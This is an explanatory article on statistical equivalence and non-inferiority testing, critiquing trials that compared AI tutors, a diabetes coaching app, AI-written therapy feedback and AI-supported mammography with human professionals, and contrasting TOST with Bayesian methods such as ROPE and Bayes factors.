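They also checked an exclusion that applied only to students with AI tutors. These students' sessions counted only if they sent at least three messages and attempted at least five practice answers. This rule removed 186 sessions and resembles the one-sided per-protocol analysis that can bias an equivalence trial. Restoring 184 of them moved the estimated difference slightly in the AI tutors' favour, from −0.58 to −0.43. A further 173 sessions were incomplete. The paper lists those by section but not by condition, so readers cannot tell whether students abandoned one kind of tutor more often.

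In another check, the team compared learning gains without adjusting for students' first scores or the order of the tests, and grouped human sessions by tutor. This analysis did not show equivalence in either section. They conclude that the Quantitative result depends on how they specified the model.

The adjusted analysis is the better one, because the students with human tutors started about 5 points lower in both sections and had more room to improve. Northcutt and colleagues attribute the lower scores to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the order of the Verbal tests, which 57 students with human tutors took in one order and 22 in the other, while the AI group split 499 to 501. If each student had an even chance of either order, a split as uneven as the human group's would occur roughly once in 10,000 trials. The model adjusts for test order, but the uneven split suggests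 that some part of the procedure, perhaps the scheduling of video calls, worked differently for the human group. It does not prove that anything went wrong in assigning students to tutors.

The paper gives an ethics protocol number but mentions no preregistration or sample-size calculation, so readers cannot confirm that the researchers chose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. This matters little for the combined result, which would have passed the equivalence test with a margin about half as large. It matters more for the Quantitative result, which needed a margin of at least 3.56 points to pass. Handshake AI has published the de-identified data and the code, so critics can test other models and margins.

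### Twelve AI tutors against one human group

The pooled result averages over many AI tutors, but a student or a school uses one. Northcutt and colleagues therefore compared 12 AI tutors separately with the same 140 human sessions. They left out a thirteenth, Anthropic's Sonnet, because its version changed between the sections. Six of the 12 passed the test at the 5% level, without correction for running 12 tests.

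These 12 comparisons need a correction, unlike the two tests within TOST, because each AI tutor has its own chance of passing by mistake. If all 12 truly fell short by exactly the margin, up to 0.6 of them would pass by mistake on average. Six passed, which is far more, so the passes are probably not all luck. But the tests are not independent, because if the students with human tutors happened to do poorly, every AI tutor would look better.

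The simplest correction for multiple testing divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.004 for each AI tutor. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest of those that passed, would fail the corrected test because its p-value was 0.044, roughly ten times the threshold. Its estimated gap was −1.09 points, with a 90% interval from −3.93 to +1.75. The lower limit is just within the 4.09-point margin but outside the stricter 3.52-point margin that would preserve half of the human tutors' estimated benefit.

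The gap between Gemma and the human tutors also depends heavily on the adjustments. Gemma's students gained 12.7 points on average and the human tutors' students gained 15.6, a raw gap of 2.9. Adjusting for first scores and section reduces the gap to 1.8, and the statistical model used for the equivalence test reduces it to 1.1. These adjustments are legitimate, but a claim about one tutor with 159 sessions should not depend so much on them.

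The trial did not show that the six AI tutors that failed were worse than a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini failed when all participants were included but passed when repeat participants were left out. The trial also does not show which AI tutor teaches best. Adjusted gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, but a test for differences among the 12 AI tutors found no significant difference (p = 0.755), which does not show that they were equally good.

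### The 918-fold difference in cost

Northcutt and colleagues report that Gemma achieved equivalent gains at 918 times lower cost per percentage point. The calculation is simple:

- Gemma: $0.0667 per session ÷ 12.742 points = $0.0052 per point
- Human tutor: $75 per session ÷ 15.608 points = $4.81 per point

Both gains include what students would have gained anyway. Counting only the adjusted gain over the control group at least doubles the cost per point for both tutors, but the ratio between the two costs falls only to about 840 because the prices are so far apart.

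The cost ratio of 918 is the weaker part of the claim because it compares a retail price with a computing bill. The $75 is an hourly rate that one test-preparation company advertised in 2018, not what Handshake paid. The 7 cents cover only the computing needed to run the model. A school would also pay for software, support and perhaps an adult in the room. If these came to $5 per session, the ratio would drop from 918 to 12. An AI tutor would still be much cheaper, even with GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $21.24 per session. However, the equivalence result would not hold after a correction for multiple tests.

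### Was it the tutoring or the practice?

The control group watched videos on unrelated subjects. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that no group spent the hour working through GRE problems alone. The trial therefore shows that an hour with an AI tutor helps more than an hour of unrelated videos, but some or all of that benefit could come from practicing GRE problems rather than from the tutoring.

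Students with AI tutors answered about 21 practice problems each. In Quantitative, ten more correct practice answers were associated with a 5.6-point larger gain, after adjustment for first scores. This does not prove that practice caused the gains, because students who get more problems right may be learning faster for other reasons.

If students learn mostly from practice, two quite different tutors could produce equal gains because both kept students busy with relevant problems. A separate part of the study gives this idea some support. In 2,028 reviews, expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems and strongly preferred those from Anthropic's Opus models, but students did not learn more from the preferred material. Students with Opus 5 gained 12.6 points and students with GPT-5.4 mini gained 13.0, even though students disputed about 11% of the answers to GPT-5.4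 mini's mathematics problems. Either the experts value things that do not help students, or one hour and a 27-question test are not enough to reveal a better teacher. If the second explanation is right, the trial could also have missed a difference between AI and human tutors.

A practice-only group would help settle this. If that group gained 5 points more than the control group, tutors of either kind would be adding only a point or two, and a margin of 4.09 would be much too wide.

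### From "equivalent" to "as good as"

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI "is as good as expert human tutors for GRE learning gains" and cite a p-value of 0.015. That p-value supports a narrower claim, that gains measured immediately after one hour, averaged over 13 AI tutors and both sections, differ by less than 4.09 points from those with a small group of human tutors. "As good as" leaves out the margin and the failure to show equivalence in Verbal. A student could easily take it to mean that any AI tutor matches a human tutor in either section.

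The term "AI tutor" also covers the instructions given to the model. In an early pilot with 326 sessions, three models produced an average gain of 14.3 points with short instructions and 8.9 with detailed ones. The gap is wider than the equivalence margin, though the groups were uneven and the adjusted comparison was inconclusive. Two other models later had higher average gains with the detailed instructions. A company that uses one of these models in its own product, with its own instructions, cannot assume it will get the same result as StudentBench. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra came out too late for the trial and may well teach better, but that would need a separate test.

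Northcutt and colleagues tested students only immediately after tutoring, and they defend this by arguing that a long study's results about AI tutors may already be out of date when it ends. This is a real difficulty, but a student who takes the GRE a month after tutoring needs the learning to last that long.

Paid volunteers who had to complete an hour may also have used the AI tutors more seriously than students would on their own. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial in which undergraduates could use an AI tutor throughout a course. Access to the tutor lowered grades, and it reduced participation in the course's online learning system by 0.90 SD. The estimated academic losses were greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university. That trial had no human tutors, but it shows that an AI tutor's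 effect over a course can differ sharply from its effect in a supervised hour.

Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the government plans to provide AI tutors to disadvantaged students, though researchers warn that the evidence base for such tutors is "lacking". StudentBench tested adults on a graduate admission test, so its results are of little help in judging that plan.

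## Have AI programmes matched human clinicians and coaches in medical trials?

Some have, within the margins their researchers chose. A coaching app for preventing diabetes and a system that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) both passed non-inferiority tests against care by humans alone. A trial of AI-written feedback in online therapy for social anxiety was too small to show whether the AI matched humans.

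| Trial | What the AI did | Margin | Largest loss the data allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes prevention | Coached people through an app | 15 percentage points fewer successes | 8.2 points | Non-inferior |
| Social anxiety | Wrote feedback on patients' homework | 3.32 points on a symptom scale | 5.91 points | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| Mammography | Supported radiologists and replaced many second readings | 20% more cancers that appear between screenings | 18% more | Non-inferior |

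The diabetes trial allowed a 5% risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, and the limits for the other two correspond to 2.5%.

### An app against human coaches

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above the normal range but below the threshold for diabetes. In the United States, doctors can refer them to the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course on diet, exercise and weight loss. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025), Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to an AI-led or a human-led version of the course.

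The AI version was Sweetch, an app that comes with a digital scale. It sends short prompts about exercise, weight and food rather than working as a chatbot, and it uses reinforcement learning to adapt the prompts to each person's responses. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) describes the human version as 16 weekly remote sessions with trained coaches, followed by less frequent ones.

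Participants succeeded if they met any one of three targets after 12 months:

- They lost at least 5% of their weight.
- They lost at least 4% and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week.
- Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell by at least 0.2 percentage points.

Participants' HbA1c also had to stay below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes. With the app, 58 of 183 people (31.7%) met the criteria, compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) with human coaches. The lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the difference was −8.2 percentage points, well within the margin of −15.

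*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the trial's protocol, introduces the 15-point margin in its sample-size calculation. With 276 participants, the trial would have an 80% chance of ruling out a disadvantage of more than 15 points for the app if the two programmes were equally good. That passage gives no clinical reason for choosing 15 points.

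The sample-size calculation assumed that half of the participants would succeed. The team thought 30% to 40% was more likely but chose 50% because it requires the largest sample. This was cautious for the sample size but not for the margin of 15 percentage points, which is 30% of a 50% success rate but 47% of the 31.9% that human coaches achieved. An app that helped only 17% of people to succeed would have been within the margin.

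The result was much better than the margin required. A loss of 8.2 points is 26% of the human success rate, so the data rule out a loss of much more than a quarter of the human programme's successes. With a margin of 30% of the actual human rate, or 9.6 points, the app would still have passed. It would have narrowly failed at the stricter 2.5% level, where the limit is a loss of about 9.7 points.

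The evidence is weaker for weight loss alone. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.9% of the app group and 20.0% of the human group lost at least 5% of their weight. The lower limit for the difference was −9.7 points, a shortfall of almost half the human rate. The paper's abstract also gives 12.6% and 12.4% as the trial's combined outcome, but these figures are for one of its components. A search for studies up to August 2026 found ten others on AI lifestyle programmes for diabetes risk, none of them randomised.

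#### No untreated group

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that the app "reduced the risk of diabetes similarly" to human-led programmes. The trial couldn't measure a reduction in risk for either, because everyone was referred to a programme. In earlier research that the press release cites, people who completed a human-led programme were 58% less likely to develop diabetes. This is good evidence for the human programme, but it concerns a different outcome and doesn't show how many of the 31.9% would have succeeded without a programme.

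Some people would have succeeded without any programme, because a small fall in HbA1c is enough for success and can occur by chance or through measurement error. If 17% of people would have succeeded anyway, an app with no effect would have been within the margin. If 24% would have, even the observed result does not rule out that the app had no effect.

Lalani and colleagues found that the odds of success were 2.6 times as high for the third of participants who opened the app most often as for the third who opened it least. One would expect this if the app worked, but motivated people may both open an app more often and lose more weight.

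Of those referred to the app, 93.4% started, compared with 82.7% for the human programme, yet the overall success rates were almost identical. If nobody succeeded without starting, the success rate among those who started was 34% with the app and 39% with human coaches. That difference could be due to chance, or people who start a course of scheduled sessions may be more determined than those who start using an app. A clinic can reasonably use the overall rates to decide where to refer patients, but a patient who would certainly attend the sessions can't conclude from them that the app would work equally well.

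The choice of comparator also limits what Mathioudakis and colleagues' trial can show. The trial did not allow participants to take GLP-1 drugs, which cause weight loss. One physician who rated it for the Prevention+ service thought the real question was how either programme compares with these drugs, and that the drugs would probably do appreciably better.

### AI feedback in online therapy

In guided internet therapy, patients work through written lessons and exercises, and a therapist comments on their homework about once a week. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested whether an AI could write the comments. They randomly assigned 263 Swedish adults to six groups of about 44. Four groups received feedback:

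| | Told that a human wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | True | False |
| AI feedback | False | True |

A fifth group received the same nine lessons without feedback, and the sixth waited nine weeks for treatment. The participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of their treatment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the AI feedback for most of the trial. A licensed psychologist checked every message but changed none. The human feedback came from 13 therapists, 10 of whom were psychology students in their final semester of clinical training.

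The main outcome was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, where lower is better. Participants with AI feedback ended 1.15 points higher than those with human feedback (95% interval −3.62 to +5.91). The margin was 0.30 SD, or 3.32 points. The results are consistent with AI feedback being somewhat better than human feedback, or worse by nearly twice the margin.

#### A trial that could hardly pass

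The interval extends about 4.8 points to each side of the estimate. The trial could have shown non-inferiority only if participants with AI feedback had scored at least 1.4 points better than those with human feedback. The team also ran a TOST, which could not have succeeded. Its 90% interval extends about 4 points to each side, which is too wide to fit inside the margin even if the two groups had scored the same.

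Hlynsson and colleagues had planned to enroll 480 people but stopped early. They estimated that the smaller trial had 50% to 60% power. That would be about right if all 88 people in each feedback group had given a final score, but only 48 in each group did. Given the trial's actual standard error, the chance of showing non-inferiority was about 28% if the two kinds of feedback were equally good. With all 480 participants and the same dropout rate, it would still have been only about 46%.

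The missing scores also make the estimate of 1.15 uncertain. It comes from a model that uses everyone's weekly scores, including those of people who later stopped responding. When the team analysed only people with a final score, the gap was 3.12 points, almost the whole margin. They prefer the first estimate because people who finish a treatment are not representative of everyone who starts it. That is reasonable, but with 45% of the final scores missing, the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the people who left.

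#### Does feedback help at all?

The treated groups ended 13.64 points lower than the waiting list (95% interval 9.31 to 17.96), so the programme works. The paper gives no reason for setting the margin at 0.30 SD (3.32 points), but that is about a quarter of this benefit, so it looks strict enough.

But that is the benefit of the whole programme, and both the AI-feedback and human-feedback groups received the same lessons. The AI replaced only the feedback, so the margin should be a fraction of what human feedback adds to the lessons. The trial could not detect any added benefit. People who received either kind of feedback ended 0.96 points worse than people who received none, with an interval from 4.69 points better to 6.60 points worse.

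By this measure, lessons without feedback came closer to non-inferiority than AI feedback did. The data rule out an advantage of more than 4.69 points for feedback over no feedback, but only an advantage of more than 5.91 points for human over AI feedback. Only 20 of the 44 people without feedback gave a final score, so this doesn't show that feedback is useless. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge that the result leaves the trial's assay sensitivity in doubt. If human feedback adds little, AI feedback could match it without helping much.

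#### From "not established" to "did not differ"

The abstract states that the trial did not establish non-inferiority. Its conclusion emphasises that the improvement with AI feedback "did not differ significantly from human feedback, without greater harm", and suggests that the barrier to AI-supported therapy may lie in patients' expectations rather than outcomes. Someone who reads only the conclusion could easily think the AI had matched the therapists.

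The claim "without greater harm" has the same weakness. At the end of treatment, participants with AI feedback reported an average of 4.4 negative effects, such as increased anxiety or stress, and those with human feedback reported 3.7. The interval for the difference ran from −0.60 to +1.98, so AI feedback might cause up to about 50% more negative effects than human feedback. The team set no margin for how large a difference in harms would be acceptable.

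The suggestion about expectations is not much better supported. Before treatment, participants found the idea of human feedback more credible. Being told that an AI had written the feedback made no detectable difference to their symptoms, but that interval was also wide, from 5.5 points better to 4.1 points worse.

The abstract also gives the difference as 0.10 SD but follows it with an interval in questionnaire points, −3.62 to 5.91. In SD units, the interval is −0.33 to +0.53.

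In the body of the paper, the team more carefully calls the result inconclusive. Stockholm University omits this from the headline of *AI or human?* (2026), which states that social anxiety "improved almost equally regardless of who provided the support". That fairly describes the estimate but overstates the evidence, and the university's opening summary mentions neither the margin nor the failed test.

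The team registered the trial in April 2026, eight months after they began screening participants. They say they set the margin in advance, and an ethics authority had approved the study in March 2025, but the registration was too late to show when they chose the margin. This would matter more if the trial had met the margin.

### AI and radiologists together

The Swedish MASAI trial is far larger. It did not compare an AI with a radiologist. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI changed this:

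1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score.
2. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas.

A radiologist still looked at every image, but the number of readings fell by 44%. The trial therefore tested whether radiologists can do as well with AI and fewer readings as they do without AI.

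The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, with its upper end just below the margin of 1.20.

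#### How the margin was set

Lång and colleagues say they allowed up to 20% more interval cancers after considering "the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". They were willing to accept some additional interval cancers in return for less work, at a time when many countries lack breast radiologists. They do not show how they arrived at 20%. European regulators object to this kind of trade-off in drug trials.

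At the control group's rate, the 20% margin would allow about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. For comparison, Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 44 more cancers per 100,000 women than single reading did. If all 44 would otherwise have become interval cancers, the margin would allow the loss of about 80% of the second reader's benefit. If only half would have, the margin exceeds the whole benefit, and screening with one radiologist and no AI might also have passed.

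#### How close the result was

Although the trial included 106,000 women, its precision depends on the number of interval cancers, which was only about 82 with AI and 93 without. Two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.20, and the trial would have failed. It passed because the AI group had a lower rate. With so few cases, equal rates in the two groups would have put the upper limit at about 1.34, and the trial would also have failed.

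Lång and colleagues expected at least 80% power to show non-inferiority. With the number of interval cancers that occurred, the chance of showing it would have been less than 25% if the two methods were truly equal. Reaching 80% would have required many more cases or a real advantage for AI.

Other results suggest there may be such an advantage. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers in its group and standard screening found 73.8%, a significant difference (p = 0.031). Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The higher share came mostly from finding more cancers at screening and only partly from fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers is a benefit if they would have caused harm later, but screening can also find cancers that never would. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, considers a real benefit more likely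 because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

#### "Similar" and "nonsignificant"

Reports of this trial confuse the two kinds of test in both directions. The position paper describes the 12% reduction in interval cancers as "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design". The reduction was not significant in the test for a difference (p = 0.41), but the trial passed its non-inferiority test. Someone who read only the position paper might think the AI had failed.

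In an earlier safety analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without (p = 0.052). Lång and colleagues concluded that AI-supported screening had a "similar cancer detection rate", although the same paper reports that it found 20% more cancers. The usual mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of similarity made the AI look less effective here than the data suggested. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, more accurately describes the safety analysis as evidence that detection had not declined.

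That analysis also used a lenient safety standard, which required the AI group's detection rate to be above 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 for standard screening, but a system that missed 40% of the cancers standard screening finds would still have passed. This standard may be acceptable for deciding whether to stop a trial early, but not for deciding whether to adopt the system.

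### AI therapists against human therapists

None of these trials tested a generative AI that conducts therapy by itself. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, notes that people began to claim AI therapy was comparable to human therapy after a trial by Heinz and colleagues found that a therapy chatbot reduced depression by about 0.8 SD. But that trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, as Cheng (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*. An effect of 0.8 SD may resemble what human therapists achieve in other trials, but those trials had different patients and control groups, and randomisation does not prevent these differences from biasing the comparison.

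More recent trials have had similar limits. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. This design can show whether a specialised chatbot adds benefit over a general one, but not whether either matches a human therapist, because no group was assigned to one.

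Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, assigned 90 young adults with anxiety to four weeks of therapy with a chatbot, the same kind of therapy with human peer counsellors, or no treatment. The diabetes trial had no untreated group. Huang, Wu and colleagues told participants with a peer counsellor that they were talking to an AI, which should have made expectations in the two therapy groups more alike.

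The trial's comparator and small size limit what it can show. Peer counsellors are not qualified therapists, so matching them would not show that a chatbot can replace a therapist. With 30 people per group, a 90% confidence interval for the difference in final scores would extend more than 0.4 SD to each side of the estimate, unless the researchers narrowed it by adjusting for starting scores. An interval that wide cannot fit within an equivalence margin of 0.25 or 0.30 SD, so the trial could not show equivalence at either margin.

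Whether chatbots help at all also seems to depend on the condition being treated. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that they reduced depression by 0.40 SD compared with control groups (95% interval 0.17 to 0.62). For anxiety, the estimated reduction was 0.03 SD (95% interval from a reduction of 0.145 to an increase of 0.087). This non-significant result is still informative because the interval, based on eight studies with 1,161 participants, is narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of 0.15 SD or more over those control groups. It doesn't show how newer or better chatbots would do, but a company that wants to claim its chatbot treats anxiety as well as a therapist should probably first show that the chatbot reduces anxiety more than a control condition does.

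### Which patients, which outcomes and what harms?

Kabrel argues that similar reductions in symptoms are not enough to call AI and human therapy equivalent. The list of further requirements includes:

- head-to-head trials, ideally designed to test non-inferiority
- patients like those whom therapists ordinarily treat, including severe cases
- follow-up of at least 6 to 12 months
- benefits beyond symptoms, such as better relationships
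- evidence that patients keep using the treatment outside trials
- safe handling of crises.

Hlynsson and colleagues' trial meets the first requirement and partly meets another that Kabrel raises, control for patients' expectations. It meets few of the others. The team excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and recruited mainly through social media with advertising that mentioned AI, which may have attracted people who were comfortable with it. They measured symptoms by questionnaire at the end of a nine-week course, by which time almost half of the participants in the feedback groups had stopped responding. Even a clear pass would have applied only to written comments on homework, for fairly stable patients, over nine weeks.

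The other two trials do better on some of these points. The diabetes trial followed people for a year and measured weight and blood sugar directly, though the number who developed diabetes was only a secondary outcome. MASAI enrolled almost everyone who came for screening and did not opt out, so its result should apply to ordinary patients in that programme. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which screening is supposed to prevent.

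Kabrel's list is too demanding if a treatment must meet every item on it to be called comparable. An AI that helps people with mild social anxiety does not also need to treat personality disorders, and Kabrel accepts that researchers could present chatbots as tools for a limited purpose. Kabrel's comparison also favours human therapy by crediting it with properly blinded studies, even though full blinding is rarely possible.

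The requirement about harms is harder to relax. Kabrel worries that a chatbot might miss a crisis or reinforce harmful thoughts, and these events are rare enough that a small trial may not record any. Hlynsson and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events caused by the treatment, but a serious harm that affects one patient in 50 would have a 17% chance of not occurring among the 88 people who received AI feedback. Eleven participants across the trial reported suicidal thoughts at the end, even though the team had screened for suicide risk at the start. A psychologist read every AI message before it went out, so the trial can't show what would have happened to such patients with an AI working alone.

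## Do Bayesian methods or plain intervals do better?

Bayesian methods can estimate the probability that two interventions are equivalent, which TOST cannot do. But this probability depends on what researchers assume before the trial, and they still have to choose a margin. Researchers can also report an interval without a verdict, which leaves readers to decide how large a difference matters. In a large enough trial, these methods usually lead to the same conclusion if they use the same margin.

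### The region of practical equivalence

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how probable each possible difference was before the trial. Researchers combine the prior with the data to get a posterior, which describes how probable each difference is afterwards. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the prior and the model are right.

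The Bayesian counterpart of the equivalence margin is the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of differences that researchers treat as negligible. The simplest summary is the share of the posterior inside the region. Suppose the school district uses a flat prior, which treats every difference as equally probable, and a region of 5 points in either direction. With 50 students per group and an observed gap of 1 point, there is a 77% probability that the true gap is under 5 points, a 16% probability that the AI tutor is worse by at least 5 points, and a 7% probability that it is better by at least 5 points. The last two figures match the p-values from TOST because the two calculations are the same with a flat prior.

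The psychologist John Kruschke turned the region into a decision rule. It uses the highest density interval, a credible interval in which every value is more probable than any value outside it. *On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* (2025) describes the rule:

- If the whole 95% interval lies inside the region, researchers accept "no difference" for practical purposes.
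- If the whole interval lies outside the region, they reject it.
- If the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, they make no decision.

The district would accept equivalence with 400 students per group and remain undecided with 50. As with TOST, it would also accept equivalence with 5,000 per group, although zero lies outside that interval.

Kruschke's rule is slightly stricter than TOST at the 5% level, which uses a 90% interval. If 400 students per group had produced a gap of 2.5 points, the probability of a true gap under 5 points would be 96%, and the trial would pass TOST. But the 95% interval would run from −5.3 to +0.3, so the district would be undecided under Kruschke's rule.

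### What does 79% mean in the social anxiety trial?

Hlynsson and colleagues' trial of AI-written feedback did not establish non-inferiority. They also ran a Bayesian analysis, with an equivalence region of 3.32 points in either direction on the symptom questionnaire, the same as their non-inferiority margin.

| True difference between AI and human feedback | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI worse by more than 3.32 points | 17% |
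| Less than 3.32 points in either direction | 79% |
| AI better by more than 3.32 points | 4% |

The 95% credible interval ran from −3.73 to +5.75, past both ends of the region, so the verdict was "undecided". The interval is wider than the region, so the trial could not have passed this rule, just as it could not have passed TOST.

A 79% probability is far from proof, since it leaves about a 17% chance that AI feedback is meaningfully worse, but it is still useful. A clinic that only wants to avoid worse feedback can add the 4% to the 79%, for an 83% probability that AI feedback is not meaningfully worse.

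Whether 83% is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. *On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* gives the standard rule for accepting a hypothesis. Let *a* be the loss from accepting it when it is false and *b* the loss from rejecting it when it is true. Researchers should accept it if its probability exceeds

a / (a + b).

If a clinic thinks adopting worse feedback would be three times as bad as missing a good, cheaper option, the threshold is 75% and it should adopt the AI. If the clinic thinks it would be ten times as bad, the threshold is 91% and it should not adopt the AI. A threshold of 95% implies that adopting worse feedback is 19 times as bad as missing a good, cheaper option.

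The 79% also depends on the size of the region and on how the researchers handled missing scores. A rough calculation from the published interval gives 70% for a region of 0.25 SD and 96% for one of 0.50 SD. Among participants who gave a final score, the estimated gap was 3.12 points. Using only those participants, with the original region, would lower the 79% to about 53% and raise the probability that AI feedback is meaningfully worse from 17% to about 46%. Nearly half of the final scores were missing, which is a bigger problem for the trial than the choice between Bayesian and conventional statistics.

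### Bayes factors

Pawel (2024), in *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, defines the Bayes factor as the factor by which data update the odds of two hypotheses:

odds after the trial = Bayes factor × odds before the trial.

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 3 for equivalence means that the data are three times as probable if the tutors are equivalent as if they are not. Researchers often use 3 or 10 as a threshold.

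Psychologists such as Zoltan Dienes and Jeffrey Rouder have promoted Bayes factors partly because they can support a null hypothesis, which a non-significant result cannot. The original version compares a difference of exactly zero with an alternative, and researchers must state how large a difference the alternative predicts. Suppose the district's alternative is a bell curve centred on zero with an SD of 10 points. For the trials that found a 1-point gap, the Bayes factor in favour of zero is 2.6 with 50 students per group, 5.6 with 400 and 1.1 with 5,000.

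The largest trial gives almost no support to either hypothesis over the other, even though it leaves little doubt that the true gap is less than 5 points. Its data fit a small gap better than a gap of exactly zero, but the alternative hypothesis also includes many large gaps that the data rule out. This comparison is therefore unsuitable for a district that only wants to know whether the gap is negligible.

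Richard Morey and Rouder therefore derived Bayes factors for a range of small differences. The district would take the odds that the gap lies inside the 5-point region, and divide the odds after the trial by the odds before it. Bayes factors and the region procedure can both come from the same posterior, although *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) notes that researchers have treated them as distinct. The next table shows both for the trial with 50 students per group. A larger prior SD means that the district expected larger gaps.

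| SD of the prior (points) | Probability of a gap under 5 points before the trial | Probability after the trial | Bayes factor for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 68% | 88% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 38% | 81% | 6.9 |
| 20 | 20% | 78% | 14.8 |

*On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* describes the region procedure as quite robust to the choice of prior and the Bayes factor as more dependent on it. The last three rows are consistent with this, since the probability of equivalence changes only from 88% to 78% while the Bayes factor more than quadruples.

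A company could choose its prior to make either measure look strong. With a very narrow prior, it could report a 99.5% probability of equivalence from a trial of 100 students, although almost all of that certainty came from the prior. The Bayes factor of 2.3 would show that the data had added little. With a very wide prior, the company could report a Bayes factor of 14.8, which many researchers would call strong evidence, although there would still be a 22% probability that the tutors are not equivalent.

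With the wide prior, the Bayes factor would still be 4.3 in favour of equivalence even if students with the AI tutor had scored 5 points lower, exactly at the margin. This happens because the prior gives a lot of weight to gaps of 20 points or more, which fit the data much worse than a gap of 4 or 5 points does.

### The dispute over small trials

In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Maximilian Linde and colleagues compared TOST at the 5% level, Kruschke's rule with a 95% interval, and Bayes factors with thresholds of 3 and 10. They simulated trials with 50 to 500 people per group, true differences from 0 to 0.5 SD, and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 SD. They recorded how often each method led to a finding of equivalence.

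Linde and colleagues summarize their own results in *Preprint*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. TOST and Kruschke's rule never found equivalence in the smaller trials, and they generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful, even with margins of 0.2 or 0.3 SD. Bayes factors found true equivalence more often but also led to more false findings of equivalence. The team recommended Bayes factors, especially for researchers who cannot recruit many people.

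Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson objected in *re:Linde et al. (2021)* that the comparison was unfair because the methods had different error rates. Any test can find equivalence more often if researchers accept more false findings of equivalence. They repeated the simulation with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings. This time they adjusted the threshold for the Bayes factor and the width of the credible interval until each method wrongly found equivalence in 5% of trials when the true difference equalled the margin.

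After this adjustment, Bayes factors and the region procedure had nearly identical power, whatever the prior. They also matched the "optimal" equivalence test, which has more power than TOST in small trials. For trials with 100 people per group and a margin of 0.3, the required threshold for the Bayes factor was 58.1 with one common prior, far above the usual 3 or 10. Across all settings, the threshold ranged from 4.0 to 196.2.

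With 50 students per group, the widest prior in the table above and a threshold of 3, the district would wrongly find equivalence in about 59% of trials if the true gap were 5 points. A threshold of 10 would lower this to 24%. To reach 5%, the district would have to adjust the threshold to about 15.6, and its Bayes factor of 14.8 would then fall just short.

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, replied that these results matter little for how researchers actually use the methods. They are right that researchers normally use the standard thresholds and that the methods behave differently with them. But that makes the higher error rate more worrying for readers. Campbell and Gustafson point out that the original simulation had false positive rates above 60% in some settings, even with a threshold of 10.

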